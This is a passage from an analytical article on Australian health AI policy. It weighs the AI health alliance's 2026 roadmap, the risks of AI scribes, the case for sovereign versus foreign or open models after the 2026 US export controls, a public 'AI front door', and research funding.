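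The TGA had its own reasons to act. It had revised its software rules in 2021 and belonged to international working groups on AI in medical devices, and it says its interest in scribes came from what users told it. The AI Safety Institute covers every industry, so a health roadmap is unlikely to have led to its creation. Ahpra, which Coiera credits with listening, would have had to address AI by 2024 anyway.

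The Alliance may have helped to keep certain proposals on the agenda. Government bodies have mostly supplied advice, committees and reviews. The council, the funded plan and compulsory accreditation for AI, which would have cost more or imposed obligations, were not in place by the time of the 2026 roadmap.

### "Don't walk. Run."

In 2023 the Alliance wanted clinicians warned urgently about untested generative AI, including its use for "the preparation of clinical documentation", which is what AI scribes do. Less than three years later, the Alliance was using "Don't walk. Run." as its motto.

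In August 2026, Coiera explained that the motto means moving "quickly and deliberately" to put in place the governance, skilled staff, consumer involvement and research that safe adoption needs. On this reading, it does not conflict with the position taken in 2023, since mainly the safeguards have to move quickly. At the roadmap's launch, he also rejected the Silicon Valley slogan "move fast and break things", because in health care "the things you break tend to be people".

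But the Alliance also wants faster adoption, and the 2026 roadmap devotes a section to it. The argument for this does not rely on new proof that scribes are safe. Coiera knew of no compelling studies in late 2024, the health department reported in 2025 that evidence for the benefits of AI in health care was lacking, and the roadmap cites no trial of a scribe.

The case for the government to act soon is largely that patients already ask chatbots about their symptoms and doctors already use AI scribes, so delay leaves that use unsupervised. Coiera and colleagues also cite a 2024 report by the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, for the claim that 30% of routine health care tasks could be automated, saving $5.4 billion a year. The health department cites the same body for a slightly different claim, that automation could free up to 30% of clinicians' time. Both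 claims are estimates of what might be possible rather than results from hospitals.

Coiera's own warnings about automation bias and the loss of diagnostic skill are the main problem for the motto. The standard protection against an AI scribe's errors is a clinician who checks the draft. In the health department's consultation, 88% of responses favoured always having a person to make decisions or deliver care. Automation bias makes that check less reliable. The TGA heard that some users checked a product's output less rigorously after a brief trial period.

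Loss of skill is even harder to guard against. It builds up slowly, and there is no incident to report until the AI makes a mistake that the doctor can no longer spot. For this risk at least, safeguards cannot keep up with adoption, because real-time monitoring of prescriptions would not detect the loss of skill, and studies that follow trainees for years could not finish before the tools were everywhere.

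The roadmap comes closest to a compromise in proposing national "beacon" sites, where health services would make AI part of routine care and evaluators would measure costs and clinical outcomes. These sites could provide much of the missing evidence. However, Coiera and colleagues want to judge them partly by whether other health services adopt the new service, which gives the people running the sites a reason to favour expansion. The roadmap does not specify any result that should slow adoption.

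Duffy has been more definite that better monitoring has to come first. Asked about easier approval for AI products, she said it would depend on better monitoring after sale, and that "at the moment those mechanisms aren't in place".

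## Whether Australia needs health AI under its own control

Besides national oversight, the Alliance wants Australia to control some of the AI its health services use. Coiera made this argument before ChatGPT existed. In *Whoever controls the algorithms controls the world*, Coiera (2020) warned that foreign companies or governments could manipulate the software behind power grids, telecommunications and health care. He thought Australia would sometimes have to develop critical systems from scratch, though he saw no sense in putting "digital fences" around the country.

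Coiera, Verspoor and Hansen (2023) applied the idea to health care in *We need to chat about artificial intelligence*, published in the Medical Journal of Australia. They defined "algorithmic sovereignty" as "the capability to produce or modify AI in Australia". By this definition, a country that can modify a foreign model has some sovereignty even if it never builds its own. They did not want Australia to export its clinical data and then import models others had built with that data.

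In the 2026 roadmap, Coiera and colleagues repeat parts of the article almost word for word but go further, with four recommendations on sovereign capability:

- enough "technological independence" to rely less on foreign suppliers
- the means to adjust AI for local patients and services
- ways to train AI on data from several institutions without necessarily sharing raw patient records
- generative AI under Australian governance, available nationally

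They suggest that industry might build the last of these with federal support. They do not say how much independence would be enough or what any of this would cost.

The argument for Australian control combines four worries: foreign AI may not suit Australian patients, someone abroad may cut off access to it, patient data may fall under foreign law, and the profits may leave the country. A remedy for one may well do nothing for the others.

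### Whether foreign AI suits Australian patients

Verspoor said in RMIT University's *Australia unprepared for AI in healthcare* that without some algorithmic sovereignty, AI "will not be fit for the local context". For example, an American company might sell a program that predicts which emergency patients will get worse. An Australian hospital may see different patients, order different tests and record the results differently, so the program's predictions could be consistently too high or too low. To localise the program, the hospital would compare its predictions with what happened to the hospital's own past patients, then adjust the program and test it again.

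Localising clinical AI takes skilled staff and good data. Coiera and colleagues want the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which compiles national health statistics, to make data available for AI development, including by companies. They also want a planned national data-sharing scheme to cover localisation as well as research. In the 2023 article, they warned that without local skills, paying to modify clinical AI would probably become a "huge burden" on the health system, though they did not estimate the cost.

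All this is a good argument for local expertise but a weaker one for an Australian model. A program trained in Sydney might also do badly in a remote clinic in the Northern Territory. A foreign supplier could adjust its own program if the hospital gave it the data and could check the results.

### If My Aged Care lost its AI

At the launch of the 2026 roadmap, Coiera warned that health care could become "hostage to geopolitics". According to The Medical Republic, he asked what would happen if the government built large language models into My Aged Care, the entry point for subsidised aged care, and someone then switched them off because of an international dispute. He also asked whether Australia would have a backup, and "how good is that backup?"

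Imagine a woman uses an AI assistant on My Aged Care to find home help for her father. It explains the options and helps her apply for an assessment. If the model stopped working that afternoon, My Aged Care could still have her application, but she would have to phone. She might wait an hour if there were enough staff to answer calls. If the government had cut those staff because the assistant was handling most enquiries, her father might wait much longer for care.

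The damage would depend on how much of the old service remained. A second model could take over only if engineers had already connected it to the same systems and tested its answers. If both models were American, one US government decision might affect both.

In a similar case the month before Coiera spoke, the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic responded by disabling its newest versions for everyone, Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to DW. Australia at first regained only Fable, Information Age reported in *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable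 AI but not Mythos*.

Australians lost access to these models because the American government feared that users could get around their safeguards, not because of any dispute with Australia. The Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia's interests* treats the episode as proof that the country needs sovereign capability. The episode does show that access can disappear overnight. But the controls lasted less than three weeks and covered only one company's most advanced models, so a health service that used another model could have carried on.

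The danger to public health services is still mostly in the future. My Health Record, the national electronic record, was another of Coiera's examples. The Digital Health Agency, which runs it, has no public-facing AI, according to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Digital Health Agency*, an automated summary of the agency's own statement from October 2026. The government therefore has time to arrange a backup before these services depend on AI.

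Coiera compared the risk with Australia's shortage of vaccine manufacturing at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The comparison is useful, but a country uses up its vaccines, whereas it can run a stored copy of a model for as long as it has the computers. Those computers need imported chips, so Australia would still rely partly on other countries even with a wholly Australian model.

### Patient data and the bill for foreign AI

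In its 2023 roadmap, the Alliance objected on privacy and consent grounds to clinicians putting sensitive patient data into ChatGPT on American servers. Coiera and colleagues now want guidance for cases where a foreign government can demand access to Australian patient data. Keeping the data in a Sydney data centre may not prevent this, because a foreign company running the centre may still have to obey its own country's courts.

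The economic worry extends well beyond health. Australia has no official figures for its spending on foreign AI. In the *ANU Crawford School of Public Policy Annual Lecture* in August 2026, Charlton, the assistant minister for the digital economy, estimated that Australians spend $5–8 billion a year on AI and that most of it goes overseas. He thought the bill could reach $20–40 billion within a decade. He also roughly estimated that only about 15 cents of each dollar paid to a leading AI company goes on electricity and data centre buildings, which Australia can supply, while the rest pays for chips, software, research and profit.

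Schmiede told The Medical Republic that sovereignty is in practice also a commercialisation problem. Australia has good health AI research, she said, but struggles to turn a tested tool into a large, locally owned product. An early customer can make a big difference. Charlton credits the success of Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes AI for reading medical scans, to a local radiology network that took a chance on it. Canberra Health Services did something similar when it chose the MedTalk AI scribe over rival products. MacAndrew reports that the service will use the scribe in emergency departments, specialist clinics and primary care.

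Buying local products keeps some money and skills in the country, but an Australian AI scribe can still run on a foreign language model. The people who make the economic argument can also benefit from it. Coiera declared in the 2023 article that he was a shareholder and board member of Evidentli, a digital health company, and the Alliance's members include firms that sell AI. These interests do not make the argument wrong. However, a hospital that pays more for a worse local product has less to spend on patients.

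### The case for buying overseas

Scott Farquhar, co-founder of the Australian software company Atlassian, has suggested that Australia does not need to build its own models because it can use American, European or Chinese ones. InnovationAus' *Scott Farquhar is wrong* reports this view but rejects it, arguing that Australia could lose access to those models.

Olivia Shen makes a more detailed case in the United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI*. Frontier models are the most capable ones available, and Shen cites a forecast that training one will cost more than US$1 billion by 2027. France, Japan, South Korea, India and others have spent billions on domestic AI, but Shen finds that none has matched the leading American or Chinese models. Australia would start later and with few advantages.

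Buying is also quicker. An Australian team could spend years building a model, and overseas companies could have better ones by the time it was ready. Those companies can spread their costs over customers around the world, while an Australian health model would serve fewer than 30 million people.

Shen accepts that the June controls were worrying. She proposes negotiating priority access for American allies and investing in areas where Australia is stronger, such as critical minerals, data centres and specialised data. But the United States Studies Centre's August 2026 report, *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, finds that minerals, computing infrastructure and expertise in testing AI do not yet give Australia the bargaining power it needs.

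Shen is mainly concerned with national security, where a slightly better model may find a software flaw before an enemy does. In health care, the need for the best model depends more on the task. A doctor with a difficult diagnosis would want the best model available, but an assistant that explains how to book an aged care assessment could work well even if it were some way behind the best models.

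### What the Alliance would accept

Coiera told The Medical Republic that Australia could adapt an open model fairly quickly, or make agreements with international companies to keep their technology available locally and under Australian control. The Alliance is therefore not necessarily asking for a frontier model built from scratch, which makes the disagreement smaller than it first appears. In August 2026, Coiera objected only to relying "solely" on overseas technology and policy.

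The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* favours another compromise, a homegrown model good enough to keep services going. It cites France, which backed capable models on infrastructure under French control. With such a model in reserve, a foreign shutdown would be an inconvenience rather than a disaster.

The table compares these options with simply buying a foreign service over the internet.

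| Option | Fit with local patients | Risk of withdrawal | Exposure to foreign law | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign online service | Needs local testing | High | High | Mostly abroad |
| Foreign model held in Australia by agreement | Needs local testing, and the owner may limit changes | Lower, but updates could stop | Depends on who runs it | Mostly abroad |
| Open model adapted in Australia | Needs local testing, but Australians can change it | Low for the existing copy | Low if Australians run it | Partly local |
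| Model built in Australia | Still needs local testing | Low | Low if Australians run it | More local, at a higher cost |

No option by itself makes a model accurate. A hospital could run a model on its own computers, safe from any foreign government, and still get bad advice from it.

According to Mayer Brown, the June order covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports. Under a similar order, an American company with a model in Sydney might need permission to hand it to an Australian health agency during a dispute. The agency would be safer if its agreement with the company had already provided a working copy and the legal right to keep running it.

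The federal government has been pursuing a different arrangement, in which American companies would train frontier models in Australia, according to *'Matter of urgency'* (Information Age, 2026). The companies would presumably still own the models. *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (Hendry, 2026) reports that local technology companies and AI experts told a Senate committee in October that the government should not rely on this alone. They wanted it to buy from Australian firms even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements, a policy that would benefit the companies among them.

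Open models, which their developers publish for others to download, run and alter, have become a much more realistic choice. Charlton said in August that the best were nearly as capable as frontier systems at about a third of the price, and that a mid-sized organisation could use its own data to make one better than a frontier system at a narrow task. He also cited their fast-growing share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models. That growth is evidence of their popularity, and perhaps of their low prices, but not of their safety in a clinic.

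The best open models in late 2026, such as Kimi from the company Moonshot, come from China and are some months behind the leading closed models. Moonshot could not remotely switch off a copy of Kimi that Australia ran on its own computers, but it could stop publishing new versions.

Trust is also a problem. Coiera wrote in 2020 that deep learning is so opaque that malicious design can be very hard to detect. Running a Chinese model on Australian computers would not remove that risk. Australia could choose a European open model instead, perhaps with some loss of performance, or test a Chinese one heavily and keep it away from the most sensitive tasks.

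Control is therefore a matter of degree, which is why the Tech Policy Design Institute's *Expanding AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2026) assesses 103 AI capabilities separately. For health care, the cheapest sensible start is probably to keep a tested open model as a backup for essential public services and employ staff who know how to run it. A national model for every hospital would need a much stronger case.

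### The AI front door

An AI front door is an AI service that is a person's first point of contact with the health system. According to the roadmap, front doors can, for example, answer health questions, book appointments and direct people to emergency care. Coiera and colleagues want the government to add one to services such as My Aged Care and 1800 Medicare. Macquarie University describes the proposal as a single national front door, but the recommendation is to use AI within and across existing services.

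The Alliance fears that commercial chatbots will take this role first. Coiera said ChatGPT alone answers 230 million health and wellness questions a week, which is OpenAI's own estimate and presumably a worldwide figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also pursuing health products, which could connect to users' medical records and steer users towards particular services. A company that did this for millions of Australians would have a lot of influence over where they sought care, and commercial reasons to use it. Schmiede was concerned that people would no longer know where to go for health advice.

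A public front door would give people an alternative with Australian information and no products to sell. Many people would probably stay with ChatGPT or whichever chatbot they already use for everything else, so the government's version would have to be nearly as convenient. People who cannot or will not use AI would still need the phone line.

A government assistant would also have to meet the standards that the Alliance wants for everyone else. Coiera doubts the distinction between products that diagnose and products that claim only to help people understand health information, saying "If it walks like a duck, it probably is a duck". An assistant that decides whether chest pain needs an ambulance seems to be diagnosing, so the TGA might well have to treat it as a medical device.

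The front door also makes the sovereignty problem more urgent. My Aged Care does not use an AI model now, so it cannot lose access to one. Coiera and colleagues recommend both the front door and Australian-governed generative AI, but do not say that the Australian-governed AI should come first. If the government builds the front door on a foreign model because that is quickest, it will create the dependence that Coiera warns about.

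### Trials and research money

In 2023 the Alliance used two figures to argue that Australia was falling behind. None of the 84 randomised trials of clinical AI published between 2018 and 2023 took place in Australia. The United States had 31% of them and China 29%. Between 2018 and 2022, AI also received only 0.9% of the grant money from the two main federal funders of health research, the NHMRC and the Medical Research Future Fund. That was about $12 million a year, and most of it went to clinical teams with little record in AI.

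Both figures are now old, and the 2026 roadmap does not update them. They were also less conclusive than they seem. If Australia normally ran 2% of the world's trials, for example, it would run fewer than two of the 84 on average, so having none could partly be chance. The share of grants depends on what counts as AI research and excludes money from companies, universities and CSIRO.

The Alliance compared the grants with the more than £144 million that England had allocated to health AI research since 2018. After currency conversion, England was spending roughly twice as much per person, a smaller gap than the totals suggest.

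Neither figure measures sovereignty. An excellent trial of an American product in an Australian hospital would help to show whether it suited local patients, but the company would still control it. Australia could also build its own model and never test it properly. The lack of trials is a better argument for testing AI in Australian hospitals, whoever makes it, than for sovereignty.

The Alliance's research demands would help with that. Coiera and colleagues want specialist panels to judge grant applications that involve AI, one or more large research centres, and faster funding rounds, because the normal grant process can be too slow for urgent questions about new products. They complain that the national health and medical research strategy released in 2026 largely omits AI research. They also want the Medical Research Future Fund to invest early in shared resources such as localised language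 models. Academic researchers lead the Alliance, and Coiera ran an NHMRC-funded research centre of this kind until 2022, so they would be natural candidates for the money.

Coiera and colleagues expect that researchers with the best AI will produce better work, faster and with fewer people, and conclude that Australia needs core AI capabilities of its own. But for now the best AI is foreign, and a scientist who had to use a weaker Australian model for the sake of sovereignty would lose some of that advantage. So for research at least, Australia also needs the access to American models that Shen wants it to negotiate.
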